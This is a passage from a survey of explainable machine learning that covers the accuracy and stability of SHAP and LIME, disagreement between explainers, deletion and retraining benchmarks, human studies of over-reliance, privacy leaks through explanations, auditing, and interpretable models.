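Rerunning an explainer tests only whether its results are consistent. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (September 2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues compared explainers with a known answer. They trained a model on a US health survey of 442,067 people to predict whether a person had ever had a heart attack. The model is a sum of functions that each use one or two features, so anyone can read off its exact feature importances. They then ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the model and compared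 their feature rankings with the exact one using Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

| Explainer | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, at its plateau | 0.63 | 81% |

KernelSHAP improved with more samples, so much of its error came from sampling. LIME never converged on the exact ranking, even though more sampling would have reduced random noise. Its remaining gap probably comes from a difference between what LIME's weights measure and how importance is defined for this model. Some of KernelSHAP's remaining gap may have a similar cause, because KernelSHAP splits the effect of a feature pair between the two features.

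LIME's top ten features had an overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. This corresponds to about six correct features out of ten, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe it as misidentifying roughly half of them.

### Noise and the recording of age

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tested whether a routine choice about data changes explanations by more than they ordinarily vary between runs. Patel used two explainers on a random forest that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. After explaining the predictions for 120 people, Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of a band, without changing the forest, and explained the predictions again. As a control, Patel reran both explainers on the original ages.

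The table gives the median change in the attribution of age. A multiple above 1 means the change was larger than the noise between repeated runs.

| Age bands | SHAP, change in attribution | SHAP, multiple of noise | LIME, multiple of noise | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 of equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10 of equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
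| 3 of equal count | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5 of equal count | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10 of equal count | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

SHAP's change exceeded its noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in only two. A small change is easier to detect when there is less noise, so this doesn't make SHAP less reliable. SHAP's smallest change was more than twice its noise but less than 0.1 percentage points of predicted probability, which hardly anyone would care about. In every condition, the three most important features stayed the same in the median case.

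The larger changes are not necessarily errors either. When ages are grouped into three bands of equal width, everyone under 41 gets an age of 29.2, so SHAP explains a 40-year-old as if they were 29. Patel proves that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the attributions it would give for the original forest if the ages of the person and the baseline were changed in the same way. Still, for 45% to 94% of people, SHAP values changed by well more than the usual noise while the predicted class stayed the same. A developer who checks only that predictions survive a change in data format could easily miss its effect on the explanations.

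As a share of total attribution, LIME's noise was about five times SHAP's. But SHAP used 1,500 feature sets with 40 baseline rows each, or 60,000 predictions, while LIME used 5,000. If LIME's noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise usually does, giving it 60,000 predictions as well would reduce the ratio to about 1.5.

Patel also found that SHAP's rankings barely changed between runs, whereas Hwang and colleagues saw substantial changes. A likely reason is that Patel drew only new feature sets for each run, while Hwang and colleagues also drew new baseline rows.

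### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. From these answers, Krishna and colleagues built six measures:

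- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs in the same order.

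"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" measured how closely explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods agreed, using data on defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The results depended heavily on the data and the measure. For news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP over large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels.

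Some measures also give high scores by chance. The data on defendants had only seven features, so two lists of five features picked at random have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

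### Errors or different questions

Sarpong and Commey argue that methods often disagree because they compute different quantities. Krishna and colleagues' results partly support this. On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the gradient disagreed with both gradient × input and integrated gradients. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two methods multiply slopes by distances. As in the linear credit score example, a slope and an attribution can have opposite signs and both be correct.

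Krishna and colleagues suggest another cause: as models become more complex, different methods may produce different false explanations. Both causes can operate at once. Sarpong and Commey propose a check to separate them:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features, such as interventional or conditional values.
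3. Measure each method's sampling error by running it with a much larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these all match.

This is sensible, but it will often end at the second step, because a gradient has no baseline to match. The user then has to decide which quantity they need. Saying that the methods answer different questions also does little to help a data scientist in the interviews who saw bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientist couldn't tell from the two lists of numbers which method answered their question.

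Explanations can also mislead when methods agree. In the previous section, SHAP and integrated gradients both gave a feature an attribution of −0.64, although raising that feature slightly would have raised the output.

A model can be trained so that its explainers agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training loss that penalizes disagreement between two gradient methods. On housing data, this also raised the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME put in the same order from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable. Their method also changes the model, so it cannot help explain one already in use.

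### Error bars for explanations

Bayesian versions of LIME give each weight a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability. As Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, describe, they assume that the model's output for an altered input z is

f(z) = zᵀφ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z)),

where φ contains the weights and π(z) is larger for inputs closer to the original. Bayesian regression then gives a distribution for φ. The method of Chugh and colleagues, EAGLE, uses this distribution to choose its next queries near the original input and where they should reduce the uncertainty most. Returns diminish quickly, because the total information grows at most with the logarithm of the number of queries.

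These intervals assume that a straight line describes the model near the input. For the step function in the section on LIME, the interval would narrow around a slope that depends on the neighbourhood's width and exists nowhere in the model. A narrow interval means that LIME has estimated its line precisely, even if the line fits the model badly.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how far a few extra training cases could move a SHAP value. If n of the N cases in a leaf repaid their loans, adding m cases with unknown outcomes could move the leaf's prediction anywhere between

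n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m).

One extra case barely changes the prediction of a leaf with 20 repayments out of 60, from 0.333 to between 0.328 and 0.344. The prediction of a leaf with one repayment out of three could move to anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5. SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaves' predictions, so Zhu and colleagues can efficiently find the worst way to distribute the extra cases among the leaves. They keep the tree's splits fixed, but real retraining could choose different splits, especially when features are correlated, and the SHAP values might then fall outside the interval.

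*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual global SHAP ranking with a statistical table. The method selects the features with the largest average SHAP values, fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using only those features, and reports each coefficient with a confidence interval. The table also includes how well the regression fits and how much its coefficients vary across resamples of the data. If a model uses the square of a feature whose values are symmetric around zero, the table can show that the feature is important but has a coefficient of zero.

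Kim and colleagues calculate the intervals as if the analyst had chosen the features in advance. SHAP might have selected different features from another sample, and they do not adjust for that. The intervals also leave out the variation that retraining would add, because the regression describes only one model.

### Averaging over models

Averaging explanations over several models directly addresses the variation that retraining causes. Chen and colleagues tested this on networks that classify faults in electrical signals, using signals in which they knew where each fault occurred. Their explainer covered one part of the signal at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. For the seven fault types that gave a useful comparison, averaging over five networks raised the overlap between the highlighted region and the fault from 0.26 to 0.30, but the share of the total attribution that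 fell on the fault dropped from 0.17 to 0.15. Like the heatmap scores for photographs, neither number measures faithfulness.

The average of several models' explanations generally differs from the explanation of the models' average prediction. It also does not describe any single model, so a bank that uses one model should not explain a refusal with that average.

The spread of attributions across models may be more useful than the average, but measuring it takes many models. A result that Chen and colleagues use implies that the next model's attribution falls between the lowest and highest of S earlier ones with probability (S − 1)/(S + 1), if all the models are interchangeable draws from the same training process and ties never occur. That probability is 67% with five models and reaches 95% with 39.

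### What to report

Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist for studies that use feature attributions in July 2026. They offer it as a proposal, not an established standard. Its ten items are:

1. the model and the output explained
2. the definition and display of features
3. the baseline
4. the treatment of missing features
5. the sampling design or integration path
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
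7. the sampling budget, random seeds and uncertainty
8. the results of sanity checks
9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply

The checklist would settle many apparent disagreements, because readers could see which question each study addressed. But one of its own examples shows that it can easily miss a source of uncertainty. The example applies TreeSHAP to a credit model, using 1,000 baseline rows from the training data, and reports no sampling error. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different values. The checklist also doesn't include results from retrained models, although Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training among the open problems.

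Rerunning the explainer with new baseline rows takes little time for a single decision. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or roughly 10 seconds each. At that rate, a bank could explain Alice's refusal five times in under a minute and see which features stay near the top.

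## How explanations are tested, on models and with people

An explanation can be the same in every run and still be wrong about the model. Because the correct explanation is usually unknown, researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest, or building a model whose workings they already know. They can also test whether explanations help people.

### Deleting the top features

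The deletion test needs only the model, an input and an attribution:

1. Rank the input's features by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with a value meant to carry no information, and record the model's output.
3. Do the same with the next feature, and so on down the list.
4. Plot the outputs. The faster the curve falls, the better the explanation's score.

The insertion test goes the other way, starting from an empty input and adding the top features first.

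Both tests need a replacement value, and the choice of value can determine which explanation scores better. Suppose a credit score is 4 × income + 10 × years in the job, and an applicant has an income of 60 and 10 years in the job.

| Replacement value | Points lost without income | Points lost without years in the job | Ranking that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 240 | 100 | Income first |
| Average applicant (income 50, 4 years) | 40 | 60 | Years first |

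An explainer that uses a baseline of zero wins the first test and loses the second, even though its attributions are correct for that baseline in both. The test therefore partly measures whether the explainer and the tester happen to use the same baseline.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that this happens for linear models in general. Integrated gradients and gradient × input are among the best possible methods if the test replaces features with zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if it adds random noise. In tests of more than 15 methods on a large image network, the deletion ranking also changed a great deal with the choice of replacement. The insertion ranking was steadier, but for a bad reason, since 80% of the score came from images still far from anything in the training data.

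Deletion has the same weakness. A feature can easily seem important only because deleting it produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information had survived, and the original network had failed because it couldn't handle such unfamiliar images.

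### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed to remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. A larger drop means a better explainer.

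"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. The gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad were all worse at identifying important pixels than a random choice. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance.

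Retraining the model fixes a fault in tests that remove features in order of ranked importance and measure the drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues simulated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even as uninformative features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed.

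But the test now measures a different network, which can replace a deleted feature with a copy that the original model ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest deleting features in several stages, so that accuracy drops sharply when the last copy is deleted. This reveals the redundancy, but it doesn't show which copy the original model used.

The shape of the deleted area matters too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each bird photograph in two ways, neither of which used a model. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. The rectangle would therefore count as a much better explanation under this test.

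Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of real explainers. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. The effect of blurring may account for some of the success of the two SmoothGrad variants, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

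Retraining can also give a good map a poor score. If a map outlines a heron perfectly, deleting that area leaves a heron-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this information leak and an earlier remedy, ROAD, which fills the hole with noisy values interpolated from its surroundings. ROAD hides the outline, but the bias towards blobs remains, and blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

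### Models with a known answer

Explanation methods can also be tested on models built by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks so that each has one known behaviour. All the methods they tried were exact or nearly exact on a network that computes a weighted sum. On a network in which some features cancel others, the mean squared error was 0.055 for Shapley values estimated from random orders, 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.470 for KernelSHAP.

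KernelSHAP and the random-order method are both supposed to estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them probably comes from sampling or software settings. Because one came out best and the other worst, these results don't reliably rank Shapley values against other methods.

Testing explanations against known answers is a very good way to find bugs. DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, gave large attributions to features that had no effect on one network's output. The fault was in the Captum library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. After Lee and colleagues corrected this, the error was zero.

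They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. On a scale where 1 means all the attribution fell on the trigger, removing one part of the prompt at a time scored 1.00, LIME 0.37 and integrated gradients 0.04. In a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

Even with a hand-built model, somebody has to define the correct attribution. Lee and colleagues mostly did this by setting features to zero. In the earlier fever-and-cough example, removing either symptom lowers the risk by 80, so a removal test would give each symptom 80. Shapley values measured against a healthy patient would give each 40. A benchmark's designers have to choose one of these answers as correct and score the other as an error, although both describe the model correctly. A method that passes on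 tiny hand-built networks may also fail on a large trained one.

### Hundreds of metrics and few standards

These are only the best-known tests. *Unifying VXAI*, published in January 2026, collected 362 publications that each proposed a new metric for explanations or a variant of an old one. It excluded tests with people and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure faithfulness, and eight each come from a single publication. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a developer often can't tell whether 0.6 is good enough.

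The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with an answer assumed to be correct. Sometimes that answer comes from a hand-built model or artificial data, but often it is what human annotators marked as important. Agreement with annotators measures how plausible an explanation is to people, not how faithful it is to the model.

Metrics can also contradict one another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compared 17 methods on 20 metrics with different models, data and settings, 7,560 combinations in all. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites those results as evidence that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable. Sarpong and Commey report a similar finding by Tomsett and colleagues, that the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another.

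*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, is a little more encouraging. It applied 13 methods and 17 metrics to models that read documents from their text, layout and appearance. Several of the faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with each other, but two, monotonicity and infidelity, were unreliable. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the change in output, ranked best overall. It is a sensible way to explain a model, but it closely resembles a deletion test, which may have raised its scores.

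*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders for reasons unrelated to noise. Two of these criteria apply to explanations that select a few words. Sufficiency measures how much the model's probability falls when only those words remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those words are deleted, and a large fall is good.

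Suppose a model gives the review "Not bad at all, superb" a probability of 0.9 of being positive, and two explanations each select one word. With invented probabilities:

| Selected word | Probability with only this word | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

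"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it is enough by itself, while "not" scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it leaves "bad at all" in the review. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness does not settle which criterion to use, and that whoever picks one should justify it by what the explanation is for. This seems right. Averaging the two scores would not help anyone, and a moderator who wants to know which word to remove needs comprehensiveness.

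*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes publishing a standard card with each metric that lists its assumptions, its known failures and the ways a method could score well without being any better. The card for ROAR, for example, could list blurring the map as a way to score well.

### How often researchers ask people

None of these scores shows that an explanation is useful to anyone. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in their title or abstract that suggested an evaluation by people. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had done one.

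The true share is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required "human" or "user" just before words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" was not one of those words. A paper whose abstract said "we ran a user study with 40 doctors" would have been missing from the 253 unless it also used one of the other phrases. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. That different sample is probably a better guide to papers that propose new methods.

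Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

The best summary of the experiments is a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It combines 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made yes/no or similar choices, and measures how often they were right. Haag reports each effect as a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals.

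| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these effects are about 8 and 1.4 points. The first comparison mixes the value of the explanation with that of the prediction, so it can't show that explanations work. The second isolates the explanation, which has a tiny benefit.

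The effect may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from a poor description of how participants were assigned to groups. In the comparison with AI alone, the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The interval for the low-risk studies, −0.04 to 0.14, includes zero, so the result is compatible with no effect. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its interval also includes zero.

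Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation in this comparison:

| Type of explanation | Effect compared with AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so this doesn't prove that the types are equally good. The types did differ in studies that compared them with no support, but that could reflect the AI systems in those studies more than the explanations. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. The data can't show whether that's true, and they don't cover other possible benefits, such as learning and faster decisions.

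Explanations can produce a real gain in accuracy without helping people understand anything. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and its explanations persuade people to follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 4 points when the AI is right and lose 1 point when it is wrong, so their accuracy rises by 3 points even though they catch fewer of its errors.

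### Trust in a wrong answer

Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong. Explanations are meant to prevent this by exposing bad reasoning, but a plausible explanation can make it worse. If a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the lungs, a doctor may feel reassured, even though the lungs are where one would look for any lung disease. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or even too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

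*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of safeguard with 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians were given short descriptions of patients with breathing trouble, including chest X-rays. Without help, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model and others with those of a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

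| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps didn't increase the harm from the biased model, but they didn't reliably reduce it either: the difference was about 2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The clinicians worked on written cases rather than with real patients, but the setting was still much closer to practice than most experiments with volunteers.

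The effect may also depend on the person. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people recruited online judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Everyone saw an explanation of either the particular prediction or the model in general. When the AI was right, explanations of the particular prediction raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%, and high stated confidence nearly tripled them.

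When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions made people who enjoy hard thinking more likely to copy the mistake, and other people less likely to. The evidence is shaky because the result comes from 133 decisions, its p-value is 0.041, and the reported rates of copying don't match the regression. For people who enjoy hard thinking, the paper's text gives a rise from 17% to 24%, but the regression coefficients imply a rise from about 67% to 80%.

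Some designs have reduced over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, these designs led people to copy fewer wrong answers than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Cau and Spano also cite an earlier experiment in which providing explanations on request did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

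Romeo and Conti also find that people accept fewer bad recommendations when they put more effort into checking them, and recommend explanations that encourage this effort. Explanations can also make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, showing the AI's route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Anyone can check a route by following it to the exit, but a loan officer can't use a list of SHAP values to check whether an applicant will repay.

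## Cost, privacy and the alternative of an interpretable model

A post-hoc explanation takes computing time to produce and can reveal private information about the model or people. If an interpretable model is accurate enough, using it instead avoids some of these problems.

### Queries, gradients and retraining

The computing time for an explanation depends mainly on how many times the explainer runs the model. The times below come from studies mentioned in earlier sections, which used different machines in different years, so only the large differences mean much.

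| Method | Work for one explanation | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One backward pass | 0.03 seconds per image |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | 0.48 seconds per image |
| Covering an image patch by patch | One query per patch | 11 seconds per image |
| TreeSHAP | One pass through each tree | 0.08 seconds for 1,000 trees |
| LIME | 5,000 queries by default | Under 3 seconds for 1,000 trees, 10 minutes for an image network (2016) |
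| KernelSHAP | Often tens of thousands of queries | About 10 seconds per table row |

Permutation importance takes a lot of computation, but one calculation covers the whole model. With 50 features, 10,000 rows and five shuffles per feature, it requires 2.5 million predictions. Influence functions require one gradient per training example and an approximate calculation with the Hessian, instead of retraining the model once for each example.

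The time a model takes to make a prediction also varies widely. The interpretable model of Bin Tareaf and colleagues took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, a KernelSHAP explanation that uses 60,000 predictions would take about 13 minutes with TabICL.

More computation can reduce the error of some approximations but not others. Halving KernelSHAP's sampling error takes roughly four times as many queries. But more computation will not make an influence function predict the result of retraining a deep network, because the function estimates a different quantity.

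*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes FastSHAP, which trains a neural network to predict Shapley values so that each new explanation takes a single pass through the network. Rerunning the network won't expose an error it has learned, because the error will recur each time. A user should compare some of its explanations with slower, more exact ones.

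### What an explanation gives away

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. The attackers try to copy the model, find out whether a person's record was in the training data (membership inference), or reconstruct a person's input.

Copying is easiest with a linear model. For the bank's credit score, the gradient is (4, −2), so one gradient and one score are enough to recover the whole formula. In a study of a small network for handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. On harder images, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still a lot of queries. Counterfactuals also make copying easier, because they show where the decision changes.

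An explanation can also reveal private information about the person it describes. Suppose an applicant shares a SHAP report in which income contributes −40 points. Anyone who knows that the model's coefficient for income is 4 and the average income is 50 can work out that the applicant earns 40. Researchers have also reconstructed inputs from Shapley values on commercial services, though less exactly. This can happen even if the applicant's record isn't in the training data, so protecting that data doesn't prevent it.

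The evidence on membership inference is mixed. One attack uses the distance from a data point to its counterfactual, because training examples tend to lie further from the decision boundary than other examples. In its best reported result, on credit data, it flagged 5.13% of the people in the training data and 1% of the others. At those rates, about 84% of the flags would be correct if half the candidates were in the training data, but only about 5% if one in a hundred were. In several tests on two other datasets, the attack did little better than guessing.

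A fair test compares the same attacker with and without explanations. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Explanations Leak* for a network that classifies brain recordings. According to Oksuz and colleagues, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. The program that produced the counterfactuals also used the training data, so some of the leak may have come from the explainer rather than the model.

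*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image networks. Adding noise, clipping extreme values and masking parts of the explanations cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But a defence against one attack may not stop another. In a study of model copying that Oksuz and colleagues review, altering the explanations changed the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

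### What protective noise does to faithfulness

Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. Procedures usually meet this guarantee by adding noise. A smaller ε gives more privacy and usually requires more noise.

Noise added for privacy during training changes the model, but an explainer might describe the changed model just as faithfully. Adding noise to the explanation instead moves it away from what the explainer calculated. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that such explanations also differ each time, even for the same input. If the noise is independent each time, someone who requests 100 explanations of the same input can average away 90% of it, so the privacy guarantee has to cover repeated requests.

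Experimental results differ on how much privacy protection reduces the faithfulness of explanations. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites a study in which private training severely reduced faithfulness across many models and kinds of data. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that faithfulness mostly stayed close to its level without protection. Because there is no agreed measure of faithfulness, it is hard to tell how much these results conflict.

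In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) rewrote texts with differential privacy before training language models on them. Explanations usually became less faithful as privacy increased, although some settings avoided this trade-off. But one of the three rewriting methods set the privacy parameter ε between 500 and 1,500 per document. Even at 500, the probability of a given output can differ between two input texts by a factor of about 10²¹⁷, so the formal guarantee offers practically no protection.

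### Groups that get worse explanations

An explainer can be accurate on average and still serve some groups badly. The surrogate in the section on simple models had an R² of 0.97 but was wrong by 80 points for every self-employed applicant. Popoola and Sheppard report that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities, but their survey is summarizing other work and gives little idea of how large the gap is. A more concrete example is that feature names in Urdu and Arabic are unreadable in default SHAP plots.

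A fairness audit should therefore measure the explainer's errors separately for each group. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that debt counts more heavily against one group can't tell whether the model or the explainer is responsible. Popoola and Sheppard want people with the same relevant features to get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. Someone still has to decide which features are relevant, and people could easily disagree about whether a postcode is. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. An auditor should at least compare the decisions themselves and query the model directly.

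### What an outside auditor needs

A party that supplies both the model and its explanations can make the explanations misleading. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked whether outsiders could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations that many people receive.

An audit of local explanations can treat each one as a simple rule and a region in which the rule should match the model. An anchor already has this form, and LIME and gradients can be interpreted as linear rules that hold near the input. The auditor sees a random sample of people and estimates how many explanations have an error above a chosen limit. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall inside its region.

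The amount of data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. If an anchor covers 10% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 people on whom it can be tested. If a region covers one person in a million, the same sample will almost certainly contain nobody else from that region.

The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three nested spheres. For some points in this data, a linear explanation either is wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That is about one person in 20,000 with 10 features, and less than one in 10²³ with 50. The regions may be larger in real data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors for small tables can be auditable.

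They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or even its training data. Being able to choose queries would help, because the auditor could create test cases inside a region. But those cases might be off-distribution, and a rule that fails on them could still hold for real people. Their framework doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no region to check. Explanations that pass the audit could also still mislead in other ways.

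### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original model. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person relying on it may not know which ones. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the decision.

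Rudin thinks that following this recommendation to use a readable model usually sacrifices little accuracy when the data are tables with meaningful features. Model multiplicity supports this view, because if many different models are about equally accurate, one of them may well be simple.

The strongest test involves explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up a curve for each feature and usually a surface for some pairs of features. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared them with two standard boosted-tree models, LightGBM and XGBoost, on 40 datasets. EBMs had an average AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.919, and the other two each had 0.917. The small lead came from 16 artificial datasets, and the reported averages imply that the three models were practically level on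 the rest.

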